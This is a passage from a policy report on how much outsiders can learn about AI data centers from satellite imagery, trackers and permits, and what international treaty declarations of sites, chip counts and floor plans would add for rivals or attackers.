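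Some of a building's power may not be used for AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of the electricity used by data centers. Epoch AI reduces this problem by covering mostly sites that opened in 2024 or later, when companies were building specifically for AI. Even so, Tom's Hardware reports that traditional servers were to make up about a tenth of the Fairwater facility.

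An outsider who knows the chip and has a decent estimate of power can also make a decent estimate of chip quantity, the third of Heim and Pilz's doubts. Abilene allows a rough test, because Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* records a disclosure by Crusoe, the campus's developer, that each building would hold 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. With 105 megawatts and 1,000-watt chips, the formula gives about 60,000, which is 20 percent too high. With 1,200-watt chips, it gives about 50,000. The method works here if the observer knows how much power the chip actually draws. However, the test is not independent, because some of the six power estimates for Abilene came from Epoch AI's chip model.

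Even a company's own chip count can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, so a press release that mentions 50,000 GB200s could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. Epoch AI has found that companies usually mean the smaller number, but it checks other sources each time. A treaty declaration would avoid this ambiguity if it defined the unit and listed serial numbers.

### When an exact count would change a ranking

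Anyone comparing sites may care less about the exact size of each than about which is larger. The error figures make it possible to work out how often an outside observer would get the order right. (This is again the report's own arithmetic.)

Assume that errors are lognormal, which means that an estimate is as likely to be 1.4 times too high as 1.4 times too low, and that the errors at two sites are independent. In a normal distribution, 80 percent of cases lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle. A factor of 1.4 therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of ln(1.4) ÷ 1.28, or about 0.263, on a logarithmic scale. When an observer compares two such estimates, the errors combine to a standard deviation of 0.263 × √2, or about 0.371. If one site's estimate is *r* times the other's, and the observer has no other reason to think either site larger, then:

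*Chance that the order is right = Φ(ln r ÷ 0.371)*

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of cases that fall below a given number of standard deviations.

| Larger estimate ÷ smaller estimate | Chance that the order is right |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 60% |
| 1.25 | 73% |
| 1.5 | 86% |
| 2 | 97% |

In Epoch AI's list of early November 2026, New Carlisle was estimated at 1,037 megawatts, 1.1 times Colossus 2's 946. On these assumptions, an observer could be only 60 percent sure that New Carlisle was bigger. The fifth-largest site, DayOne's Nusajaya in Malaysia, was estimated at 473 megawatts. New Carlisle's estimate was 2.2 times that, so the chance that it really was larger was about 98 percent. Outsiders can therefore tell the biggest campuses from much smaller ones, but they can't confidently rank sites of similar size.

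The assumptions are rough. Two sites with the same owner and cooling design would probably share some errors, which cancel out in a comparison, so the observer would do better than the table suggests. There is also more evidence about large campuses such as Abilene than about the average site. But with a lognormal error of this size, an estimate would almost never be off by a factor of four, and the first result for Fairwater was about four times the current estimate. If errors like that sometimes go unnoticed, the observer would be right less than 97 percent of the time even at a ratio of 2.

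The order also depends on whether the observer ranks sites by power or by computing capacity. New Carlisle led the early November list by power but was third by computing capacity, with 818,000 H100-equivalents, behind Colossus 2 with 1,112,000 and Abilene with 1,019,000. Amazon fills its AI data centers with its own Trainium chips, which by Epoch AI's estimates deliver less computing per megawatt. An attacker who wanted to set back a rival's AI program would presumably care about computing capacity, and estimates of it combine the error in power with the error in chip type. Some sites are nearly tied, such as Meta's Prometheus (770,000 H100-equivalents) and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta (769,000) in another version of Epoch AI's list.

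An accurate declaration of chip types and counts would remove this doubt. The reader could calculate each site's capacity from public data sheets and rank the sites, even those with similar capacities. The gain would vary greatly from site to site.

An attacker would gain little from a declared chip count at Abilene, because Crusoe has already disclosed the number of chips per building and the estimates agree with it. The gain would be much larger at Amazon's sites. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover it. The data on Amazon's chip purchases are also partly circular. A declared count could move New Carlisle up or down a ranking of sites by a place or more. The gain would also be large at Google's older campuses, which combine several generations of TPU in buildings that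 draw the same power, and at Huawei's sites in China, where outsiders have less evidence about the chips.

Outsiders may have no estimate at all for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that, the cooling equipment starts to look like that of any hospital or office block, so everything in a declaration would be new to a potential attacker.

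All this assumes that the rival believes the declaration. Outside estimates could expose a gross lie about a large site, such as a state declaring only a tenth of the chips on a campus, but not a modest one. If a state declared 45,000 chips in a building that held 57,000, the false figure would be well within the error of the estimate, and the rival would need inspectors in the building to find out.

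## What can be learned about particular buildings and their interiors

The most detailed schemes for declarations would go beyond a chip count and list what each data hall is for, what hardware it holds and how the operator has laid it out. Two close studies of individual sites help show how much of this outsiders can already find out. The Federation of American Scientists examined Khazna's data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and the first of xAI's Colossus sites in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia building by building, though outsiders have fewer documents to work with in China. The studies are not fully independent, because the Federation's author had also analyzed images for Epoch AI.

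### Ajman and Colossus

Ordinary optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so their images show the outside of a building but not its interior. If each pixel is 50 centimeters across or less, an analyst can identify data halls, offices, generators, substations and cooling towers. Seeing the small fans on air-cooled chillers usually requires pixels smaller than 30 centimeters. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-meter pixels, which are enough to show when builders clear a site. A recent sharp image costs hundreds to thousands of dollars, which a government can afford but a researcher may not be able to.

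The Federation of American Scientists compared eight images of Ajman, taken from May 2024 to November 2025, with Khazna's announcements. In October 2024 the company announced a 100-megawatt data center with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each, and said that work had begun. An image from the previous day confirms this, showing disturbed ground inside the site's perimeter. Two fenced construction yards were already visible there in May 2024, although nobody could have known from that image what Khazna planned to build.

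Khazna's later statements were less accurate. On April 21, 2025, it reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but in an image from April 3, part of the building doesn't yet have a foundation, and the frame looks close to complete only in August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also first expected the site to be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it was promising only an initial phase, in December 2026.

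In January 2026, Elon Musk wrote that Colossus 2 was the world's first gigawatt training cluster. According to ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026), Epoch AI found that the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, too little to run its 550,000 chips at full power even in winter.

Khazna and Musk both overstated construction progress, and anyone with recent images could correct them without a declaration. But images of the finished roof at Ajman could not show that there were 20 halls underneath or that each could draw 5 megawatts. Khazna published both figures in its announcement.

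Colossus was already running, so the Federation used it to show which features an analyst can identify from above. Counts of outdoor equipment can be exact. In spring 2025, photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines where xAI's permits allowed 15. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Power was harder to judge, with Epoch AI's estimates ranging from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. An operating site also changes much less on the outside than one under construction, and cars in the parking lot show only that staff are probably there.

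According to the study, an image taken in the months before the roof goes on can show the floor of the hall, and an analyst may be able to estimate from it how many rows of racks the finished building will have. Neither case study includes such a count, so its accuracy is unknown. It would also show only the planned space for racks, because the operator might leave some rows empty and the chips would arrive after the roof is on.

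Even so, a roof hides a floor plan less well than it seems to, because sellers of satellite images keep archives, and old images are easier to get than new ones. Someone who becomes interested in a building years after it opened may still be able to buy a picture of its foundations, if a satellite took a sharp one under a clear sky during the weeks when they were exposed.

### Horinger, building by building

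Epoch AI estimates that in August 2026 Huawei's Horinger campus had 170 megawatts of IT power and a computing capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI based the estimate on seven sharp satellite images, its own cooling model, data on Huawei's chips, and what Huawei and local officials have published.

Builders began clearing land in three zones at once in October 2023, after an official ceremony. The West and South Zones later received enough cooling for AI work, but the North Zone did not, so Epoch AI counts AI buildings only in the West and South.

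Deciding when each building had started up took more care. A satellite records the different colors of an image a fraction of a second apart, so anything that moves leaves colored fringes. Epoch AI's analysts found such fringes on some cooling fans at Building 1 in June 2025. Since the building also looked finished, they judged that it was running. In March 2026 they saw what appeared to be water vapor above some of its cooling towers. Building 4 also had cooling towers by then, but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it, so the analysts did not count it as fully operational. They did so in May, when its fans were turning and there were cars out front, and they counted Building 5 as operational in August.

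Spinning fans show that a building is operating, but they are a poor guide to how heavily its computers are being used, because a half-idle hall and a busy one could look much the same in an optical image. The internet company Tencent has estimated that the GPUs (graphics chips, the usual hardware for AI) in Chinese computing centers are in use less than 30 percent of the time on average, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026).

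Epoch AI relied more on announcements for the next two buildings. A local government notice reported a "completion acceptance filing" for Building 2 around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI took this to mean the structure was complete, allowed three months for Huawei to install servers, and expects the building to open in late December. Building 6 was still under construction in August. It can reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950 chips, and Epoch AI projects it will open in February 2028, based on how long earlier buildings took.

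The weakest part of the estimate is its assumption about how full the buildings are. Outsiders cannot count the occupied racks, so Epoch AI applies the reported average occupancy for the whole Horinger New Area, about 76 percent, to each building. If Huawei had filled every rack in the three running buildings, their computing capacity would be about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of the estimated 81,000.

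Epoch AI also published a longer report on Horinger, but its cross-checks do not settle what share of the racks is in use. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* relays a figure of 286 megawatts for the four buildings with dense cooling, which the analysts compared with the capacity of the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts). Applying the 76 percent occupancy rate to 286 megawatts gives 217, almost exactly the 216 megawatts that Epoch AI's record projects for the same buildings. The comparisons therefore support only the estimate of how much equipment the buildings could run. The chip counts, about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, come from estimates of Huawei's sales. Xataka and TecnoAndroid's *Huawei, il data center di Horinger visto dallo spazio* both say the method used no official data, but at least the occupancy rate and the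 opening of Building 2 came from official data.

Horinger's local authorities also report 62 data center projects at various stages, according to El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026). Official documents put the area's AI computing capacity at 146,000 petaflops, or 146,000 × 10^15 operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that the Huawei campus alone can perform 160,000 × 10^15, even though it is only part of the area. The officials probably counted 16-bit operations, while Epoch AI counts 8-bit ones, which AI chips typically perform about twice as fast. If so, the whole area can perform about 292,000 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, and the Huawei campus accounts for a little over half of that.

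Companies also reveal their plans. In Ulanqab, another computing center in Inner Mongolia, the energy company Envision announced a campus with room for a million GPUs and a planned capacity of two gigawatts. The AI developer DeepSeek advertised a job there for a senior data center engineer, which analysts took as a hint that it planned to build, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026).

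Outsiders, then, can learn more about a large Chinese campus than one might expect given China's lower transparency. At Horinger they know how many buildings there are, roughly when each started up and roughly how much power each can use. But Horinger may be easier to learn about than other campuses, because Huawei and the local government wanted people to hear about it.

### What stays out of sight

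Outsiders often don't know who uses a data center, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from Oracle, Amazon and others, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for a particular site is often secret. Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user, which the building's exterior would not reveal. A site's location also reveals little about who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many systems are available remotely, for example through cloud services. Local officials say that more than 80 percent of Horinger's capacity serves Beijing, about 400 kilometers away, but that is an average for the area and does not identify the customers in any one building.

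Outsiders also can't see how much of a site's capacity goes to training. The same chips can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Under the MIRI draft, states would report large training runs in advance, so a rival would learn things about how a building is used that no satellite could show.

Network links are also hidden. The buildings that Epoch AI counts as one data center "may or may not be networked together". Fast links let many machines work on a single job. Huawei, for example, sells its largest systems as supernodes, in which several physical computers operate as one logical machine (Global Times, *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows*, 2026). Six connected buildings might be able to train a model that they could not train without the links. The register in the MIRI draft would list these links.

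Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, so analysts can't use fans to estimate the buildings' power, and they lack the signs that showed when Horinger's buildings had started up. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as racks draw more power.

Epoch AI leaves Horinger's North Zone out of its AI total because the zone lacks the expected cooling. That is probably right, since Huawei built heavy cooling in the other two zones. But the Amazon case in Mississippi shows that a building without visible heavy cooling can hold AI chips, so the North Zone might too. A complete declaration would reveal whether it does.

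### Blueprints and heat

The blueprints in some permit files come closer to a declared floor plan than any satellite image does. But a developer may draw them up years before the servers arrive, and has little reason to show the racks in an application about air pollution. Outsiders may not have blueprints for a site, and Epoch AI does not list permits among its main evidence for Horinger. Neither Epoch AI's methodology nor the Federation's study compares a permit blueprint with a finished data hall.

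Thermal satellites might help show whether a building is running. The British company SatVu launched one, HotSat-2, in March 2026, with pixels 3.5 meters across. SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns* reports that the satellite became operational on June 29 and that it does not see through walls. It picks up heat from roofs, chillers and electrical equipment. A warm roof might show that the hall below was busy, but not who was using it or for what.

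So far the evidence for data centers is largely one thermal image of a bitcoin-mining center in Rockdale, Texas, which SatVu released in December 2025. Satellite Evolution Group's *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (2025) reports the company's claim that the image clearly showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. This was the seller's own interpretation, and the operator's power records were not available to check it. The image was also old when SatVu released it. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the company's first satellite took it before the satellite's camera failed, and ESA's *About HotSat-1* dates that satellite's working life to the second half of 2023.

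HotSat-2 has so far provided little evidence about AI sites. The early images in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) show energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia. The satellite photographed the Cuban site, a refinery, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude, which suggests that thermal images can be timely. But this doesn't show what such images would reveal about a data hall, and the Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal images of operating data centers as a subject for future research. A convincing test would compare a series of images with the measured power of an AI site.

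If the method works, it will mostly benefit people who depend on open sources. According to The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026), the United States is thought to have powerful thermal satellites already, whose images it shares only within the Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A declaration that Building 5 was running might therefore tell a research group something the US government already knew.

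### New details and useful ones

If a state declared the function, hardware and floor plan of every hall at Horinger, nearly all of that information would be new to the public. Outsiders have one estimate of computing capacity for each building, based on sales data and an average occupancy rate, and no information about individual halls. Even a major power would have trouble observing the interior by satellite, although its spies might be able to learn about it.

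How useful the new details would be to an attacker depends on how much the attacker could damage at once. An attacker who could disable a whole building would stop everything inside it, regardless of which hall held the newest chips or how the rows were arranged. The floor plan would therefore add almost nothing for this attacker, even though it would be new information and looks like the most alarming item in such a declaration. It would be more useful to a spy or saboteur who had to get inside, so leaving floor plans out of a declaration would protect a site from intruders much more than from missiles.

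Details about whole buildings are more sensitive, because an attacker who could disable only one or two would have to choose which ones. A declaration would help little with that choice at Abilene, where the buildings are alike. It would help more on a campus that mixes AI with ordinary computing, or new chips with old ones. An attacker able to disable an entire campus would care only about its totals.

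Whatever the attacker can damage, a building's tenant affects the decision whether to attack it at all. A declaration might confirm that a building does military work, which would expose it, but it might equally show that a suspected military site serves a bank, which might protect it. Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China both have complexes in Horinger. None of the drafts considered earlier would require the register to list tenants, although inspectors would probably learn many of the names.

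### How a declared interior ages

A site's declared location stays accurate longest, and a declared floor plan may stay accurate until the next refit, but a hardware inventory goes out of date much sooner. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares costs over three years because data center GPUs often last only that long. If an operator replaced its chips evenly over three years, an inventory that was accurate when declared would be wrong about 8 percent of them after 90 days and a third after a year.

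Sites can grow so quickly that a yearly declaration would fall behind. Horinger went from an estimated 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. Colossus 1 grew even faster, doubling from 100,000 to 200,000 in less than six months between September 2024 and February 2025, according to Epoch AI. New chips can also raise a building's capacity without visible construction. According to Global Times, Huawei plans a new generation of Ascend chips every year and expects the Ascend 960 series to perform about twice as well as the one before.

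Updates every 90 days, as in the MIRI draft, would keep the register close to accurate for the states that received it, but a single leaked copy would go out of date. A copy leaked in 2026 would probably still identify the right buildings in 2030. By then, however, the owners would have replaced much of the hardware listed in its chip inventory, the part of the register that outsiders could not have worked out.

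## How smaller and hidden sites change the answer

Colossus, Abilene and Horinger are well known, but probably more than half of the world's AI computing capacity is at sites that no public tracker describes. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45 percent of the total, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent, so the missing share could be anywhere from about 22 to 70 percent.

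### What it means to be missing from a tracker

Most of the reasons a site might be missing from Epoch AI's database have nothing to do with secrecy. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, covers the United States better than other countries, and leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024 and many sites below 100 megawatts. A large campus from 2022 could therefore be missing even if the local newspaper had written about it for years. Coverage also depends on how much time the researchers have had. Koopmanschap and Barten, who seem to have used an earlier version of the database, put its coverage at only 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips.

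A government with its own satellites can probably detect sites well below 100 megawatts, down to about 10. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 survey in which Pilz and Heim estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. The survey probably missed some Chinese and company-owned sites, but an intelligence agency could examine even twice that many buildings one at a time. The US or Chinese government may well know about a 40-megawatt site that is missing from Epoch AI's database. Finding everything above 0.1 megawatts would be a much bigger job, since Pilz and Heim estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 such data centers.

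The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin and comes largely from a program by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centers. The program detected every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one open study can't show how small a site an intelligence agency could find.

The agencies may not already know everything, though. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing without relying on other countries' cooperation, which suggests that its researchers weren't confident that good ways already existed. A site's absence from a tracker shows that the public would have trouble learning about it, but it is weak evidence about what a major power knows.

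### Whether open sources are closing

A declaration would also add more for anyone who relies on public sources if those sources got worse. Satellite images became harder to buy during the war with Iran in 2026. In March the American company Planet Labs began delaying its images of the Middle East by 14 days, to keep adversaries from using them to attack the United States and its allies. On April 4 it said it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the conflict region taken since March 9. According to Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026), the US government had asked all imagery providers to do the same. An email quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review shows that the request was voluntary. Another large provider, Vantor, also restricted images of parts of the region, but said in Gohd's *'It probably will start a precedent'* that it had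 not acted on a specific government request.

A restriction of this kind mainly hides recent changes. Images from before March 9 still show where the buildings are, so an attacker could know a site's location but not its current state. The restriction reduces what journalists, researchers, armed groups and smaller states can see, but not what a country can see with its own satellites.

Confidentiality agreements between developers and local governments are much more common. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had signed one, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026) reports that such agreements covered four of the state's seven major projects and some officials knew about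 projects more than a year in advance. In Hermantown, Minnesota, an agreement stopped the city from sharing information about Google's proposed 1.8-million-square-foot data center. The Minnesota House of Representatives reports that the information came out only after a public-records request.

These agreements usually delay disclosure rather than prevent it. A developer eventually has to apply for approval and clear the land, and by then the project is visible to neighbors and satellites. Legislators in at least ten states have also introduced bills to restrict or ban the agreements, according to the campaign group Public Citizen. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that one bill has passed the Pennsylvania House and that Microsoft has promised to stop using such agreements with local governments.

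Officials did not redact a permit in any of these cases. Redaction would do more lasting damage to outside estimates, which often depend on permits. So far, American public records on data centers seem to be coming out later but with nearly as much information. Access to commercial satellite images is less secure, since a government can restrict it with one request to a few companies.

### Small sites that a state would declare

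Many of the small sites in a full register would be new to outsiders, so declaring them could reveal both that they exist and what they are for. Outsiders could often see a building, or even learn that it uses a lot of electricity, without knowing its purpose. A large, steady load might belong to a bitcoin mine, for example. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the US government has identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts.

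But the number of new addresses is a poor measure of what an attacker would gain. Imagine a state with six large campuses that hold 72 percent of its computing capacity and 56 small sites that hold half a percent each. A rival already knows all six campuses and half the small sites. A full list would expose the other 28 sites, which together hold only 14 percent of the state's capacity.

Now imagine a more dispersed state, whose six campuses hold only 30 percent of its capacity. The other 70 percent is spread over 140 small sites, again with half a percent each. If the rival again knows all the campuses and half the small sites, the list exposes 70 more sites with 35 percent of the capacity. If the small sites are equal in size, the general rule is:

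*Share newly exposed = share held at small sites × fraction of small sites the rival did not know*

| | Concentrated state | Dispersed state |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at six campuses | 72% | 30% |
| Capacity at small sites | 28% at 56 sites | 70% at 140 sites |
| Capacity the rival can already locate | 86% | 65% |
| Sites the list newly exposes | 28 | 70 |
| Capacity the list newly exposes | 14% | 35% |
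| Fewest sites that hold half the capacity | 5 | 46 |

An attacker that wanted to destroy half the capacity would not need the list in either case. In the concentrated state, hitting five campuses would be enough. In the dispersed state, the attacker would have to hit all six campuses and 40 small sites, but it already knows of 70 small sites.

The list starts to matter if the attacker wants to destroy more capacity. To remove 80 percent of the dispersed state's capacity, it would have to hit 106 sites, and without the list it would lack the addresses of 30 of them. Few attackers could strike that many sites, and those that could are mostly major powers, which are also the most likely to know the small sites already.

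These results depend heavily on the assumption that the rival knows half the small sites. If it knew only a tenth of them, the list would expose a further 25 percent of the concentrated state's capacity and 63 percent of the dispersed state's. Without the list, the rival could locate only 37 percent of the dispersed state's capacity, so it would need the list to destroy half. A rival with only open sources may know closer to a tenth of the small sites. If the state had a total of a million H100-equivalents, each small site would hold 5,000, which is below the size that satellites can reliably pick out.

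China may be closer to the dispersed case. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* implies that the country has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents within its borders. Huawei's Horinger campus, with an estimated 81,000, would hold 4 to 5 percent of that. Six campuses of the same size would hold about 27 percent.

### What consolidation does to a strike

Requiring a state to consolidate its chips could help an attacker more than the list does. Suppose the dispersed state moved the chips from its 140 small sites into ten new facilities, each with 7 percent of its total capacity. An attacker could then destroy more than half the capacity by hitting eight sites. If the state had declared the small sites and left the chips where they were, the attacker would still have had to hit 46.

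The new facilities would also be easy to find. If the state had a million H100-equivalents, each facility would hold 70,000 of them and draw roughly 70 megawatts, so a rival's satellites could locate it without any declaration.

How much of this would happen depends on the rule. The 5,000-chip sites in the example are too big to fall under the MIRI draft's compulsory moves, so they could stay where they are unless the technical body ordered more consolidation. A state worried about a strike should probably argue harder about the power to order consolidation than about the list of addresses.

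### Training one model at many sites

Dispersing chips protects a state's ability to train large models only if the chips can still work together. They increasingly can, at least between large sites with fast connections. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleAcross Explorer*, report that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building, but used more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings for Llama 4. The GPUs in each building processed a different part of the training data and exchanged model updates with those in the other buildings. Only 11.3 percent of the network traffic had to pass between buildings.

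Meta now plans to spread training over regions that may be more than 200 kilometers apart, because no single location can supply enough power for the next models. Its engineers have built a test system with up to 500 kilometers of coiled fiber to imitate the distance. Other developers also use several sites for one model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of one developer coordinating many sites, and *PowerScale* (2026) describes Microsoft's "AI superfactory" as splitting a model between sites.

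Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger case, in which 23 sites in the eastern United States share a 10-gigawatt training run over 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The model would learn from 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in batches of 1.1 billion, so it would be updated about 1.8 million times. To finish in 100 days, the sites would have to process each batch in about 4.8 seconds and then share the results before starting the next. Sharing the results would take about 220 milliseconds, including the 24 milliseconds a signal needs to travel the length of the network. Training would therefore take at most 5 percent longer than at a single site, and the network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers.

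This is a calculation, and the closest trial cited for it was smaller, with Nvidia testing a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI also expects companies to keep preferring large campuses where they can get the power, since one site is simpler to run.

The 23 sites in the calculation would each draw between 300 and 800 megawatts, so satellites could easily see all of them. The calculation shows that a state could force an attacker to hit more sites by dividing its training among a couple of dozen conspicuous campuses. It does not cover training across hundreds of sites that nobody has noticed.

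Public evidence on training one model across separate sites is modest. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained jointly on supercomputers in Finland, the United States and the Netherlands that shared neither a file system nor a network. Several groups have trained models with billions of parameters over the ordinary internet. But Epoch AI calculates that at typical home upload speeds, the simplest method would take 5,000 years to train a model with 671 billion parameters. Newer methods greatly reduce the traffic, and small sites with dedicated fiber would do much better than homes, though it is hard to say from published trials how much better.

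Secret government sites can also train models together. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) reports that the three laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, have done so while each kept its restricted data on site. They have deployed the system on classified machines, including the supercomputer El Capitan. The published speed tests used a model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models.

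Scher and Thiergart expect distributed training to appeal most to a state that is breaking an agreement. Developers would do large training runs in a few big data centers if such runs were legal, but a state evading a ban might combine many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. They therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. This is the main argument for a low threshold for declaring sites, even though it would reveal more addresses.

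### What a declaration reveals by subtraction

A state that was hiding a site would leave it out of the declaration, so the declaration could not reveal the site's location. The declaration could still suggest that something was missing. Suppose a rival thinks a state owns 1,000,000 chips and has located 600,000 of them, leaving 400,000 unaccounted for. The state then declares 900,000 chips, including all those the rival had found. Only 100,000 are now unaccounted for, and the rival can rule out every declared building and concentrate its search on the other suspected sites.

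*Unexplained chips = estimated total − declared chips*

The weak point is the estimated total. If it could be wrong by 20 percent in either direction, the state owns between 800,000 and 1,200,000 chips, and the formula gives between minus 100,000 and 300,000 hidden chips, so the true number could easily be zero. A negative result would mean that the rival had underestimated the total or that the state had declared chips it didn't have.

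The same error mattered less before the declaration. The rival then estimated that it had not located between 200,000 and 600,000 chips, so it could be sure that it had missed a lot. After the declaration, the estimated gap is smaller, and the rival can't be sure that any chips are still missing from its count. To prove that a gap of 100,000 existed, it would have to know the total to within 10 percent.

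Public estimates of China's chips are nowhere near that accurate. ChinaTalk's count adds up chips from four sources:

| Source of computing capacity | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips China bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Capacity that Chinese users reach remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
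| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The remote capacity is mostly in Southeast Asia and would appear in the host countries' declarations, if they had joined the agreement. China's declaration would therefore cover roughly the other 1.8 million chips. A rival that compared that figure with the full 2.8 million would count a million chips as missing, although they had never been on China's territory.

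Smuggling is the least certain part of what remains. ChinaTalk raised its central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news broke that Supermicro executives had allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. This one criminal case raised the estimate by 72,000, almost as much as the whole unexplained remainder in the example.

Other figures give only partial support. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing power that Chinese models need, also came to about 2.8 million, but two estimates with such wide margins could agree by chance. A reader's comment under the article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit operations, which Chinese officials probably use elsewhere, it equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, fairly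 close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute only 1.12 million chips to China. They may be using a different unit, but the gap is still large compared with any hidden site a rival might be looking for.

If an estimate of the invented state's total had the same relative range as ChinaTalk's, it would run from about 640,000 to 1,710,000 chips. If the state then declared 900,000, the rival would know only that it could be hiding anywhere from none to about 810,000 more.

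Serial numbers could make subtraction much more precise. About half of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China came from foreign makers, mainly Nvidia. If those companies have kept good records, the United States could look for individual chips that they had sold and China had not declared, without estimating a total. It could not do this for Huawei's chips, and China would have no comparable records of American ones. A list of specific missing chips would be far better evidence of cheating than a gap between two estimates, but it would not be proof, because the chips might have burned out and been thrown away before the agreement began.

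### Underground and other hidden sites

Estimates of how large a site a state could hide rest mostly on judgment. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), inspectors would probably have trouble finding data centers that are underwater or otherwise hidden, if the people involved keep the secret well. The same is presumably true of underground sites. These estimates deserve little confidence because, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, active concealment is under-investigated.

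An underground site would avoid the methods described earlier that depend on seeing a building from above, but it would still need a lot of electricity, specialized parts and skilled people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that suppliers' records could expose a hidden data center, because it needs many unusual components besides chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds that researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors all learn something about such a project, and that some may become whistleblowers. A major power can use these sources more easily than the public can, so what it knows about a hidden site will depend more on informants than on any declaration.

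In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests and disagreed about how many inspections it would need. War on the Rocks, a defense website, notes that neither side's number came from a technical expert, and that each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Uncertainty about whether another 100,000 chips exist would call for a similar judgment.

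### Whether a hidden reserve protects the declared sites

If a state has hidden some of its chips, an attacker gets less from destroying the rest. How much less depends on what the attacker wants.

Even a small reserve could defeat an attack meant to stop the state from training powerful models. In 2025 Epoch AI described Grok 4 as the largest training run so far, and its figures imply that the run took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Running together at 30 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents could do that much work in about 97 days, and they would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in less than five hours. The declared sites might still be offline when the 97-day run finished. Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in September 2026, months after Iranian drones hit them, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI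 Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

That calculation assumes the hidden chips are at one site or have very good connections. If they were scattered over many small sites, the run could take much longer.

An attacker with a more limited aim might not care about the reserve. Destroying 900,000 of a state's 1,000,000 chips would leave it with a tenth of its capacity, a severe setback in any competition over AI. If the aim was to damage the economy, hidden chips would hardly help the victim, because it could not rent them to banks and hospitals without revealing them.

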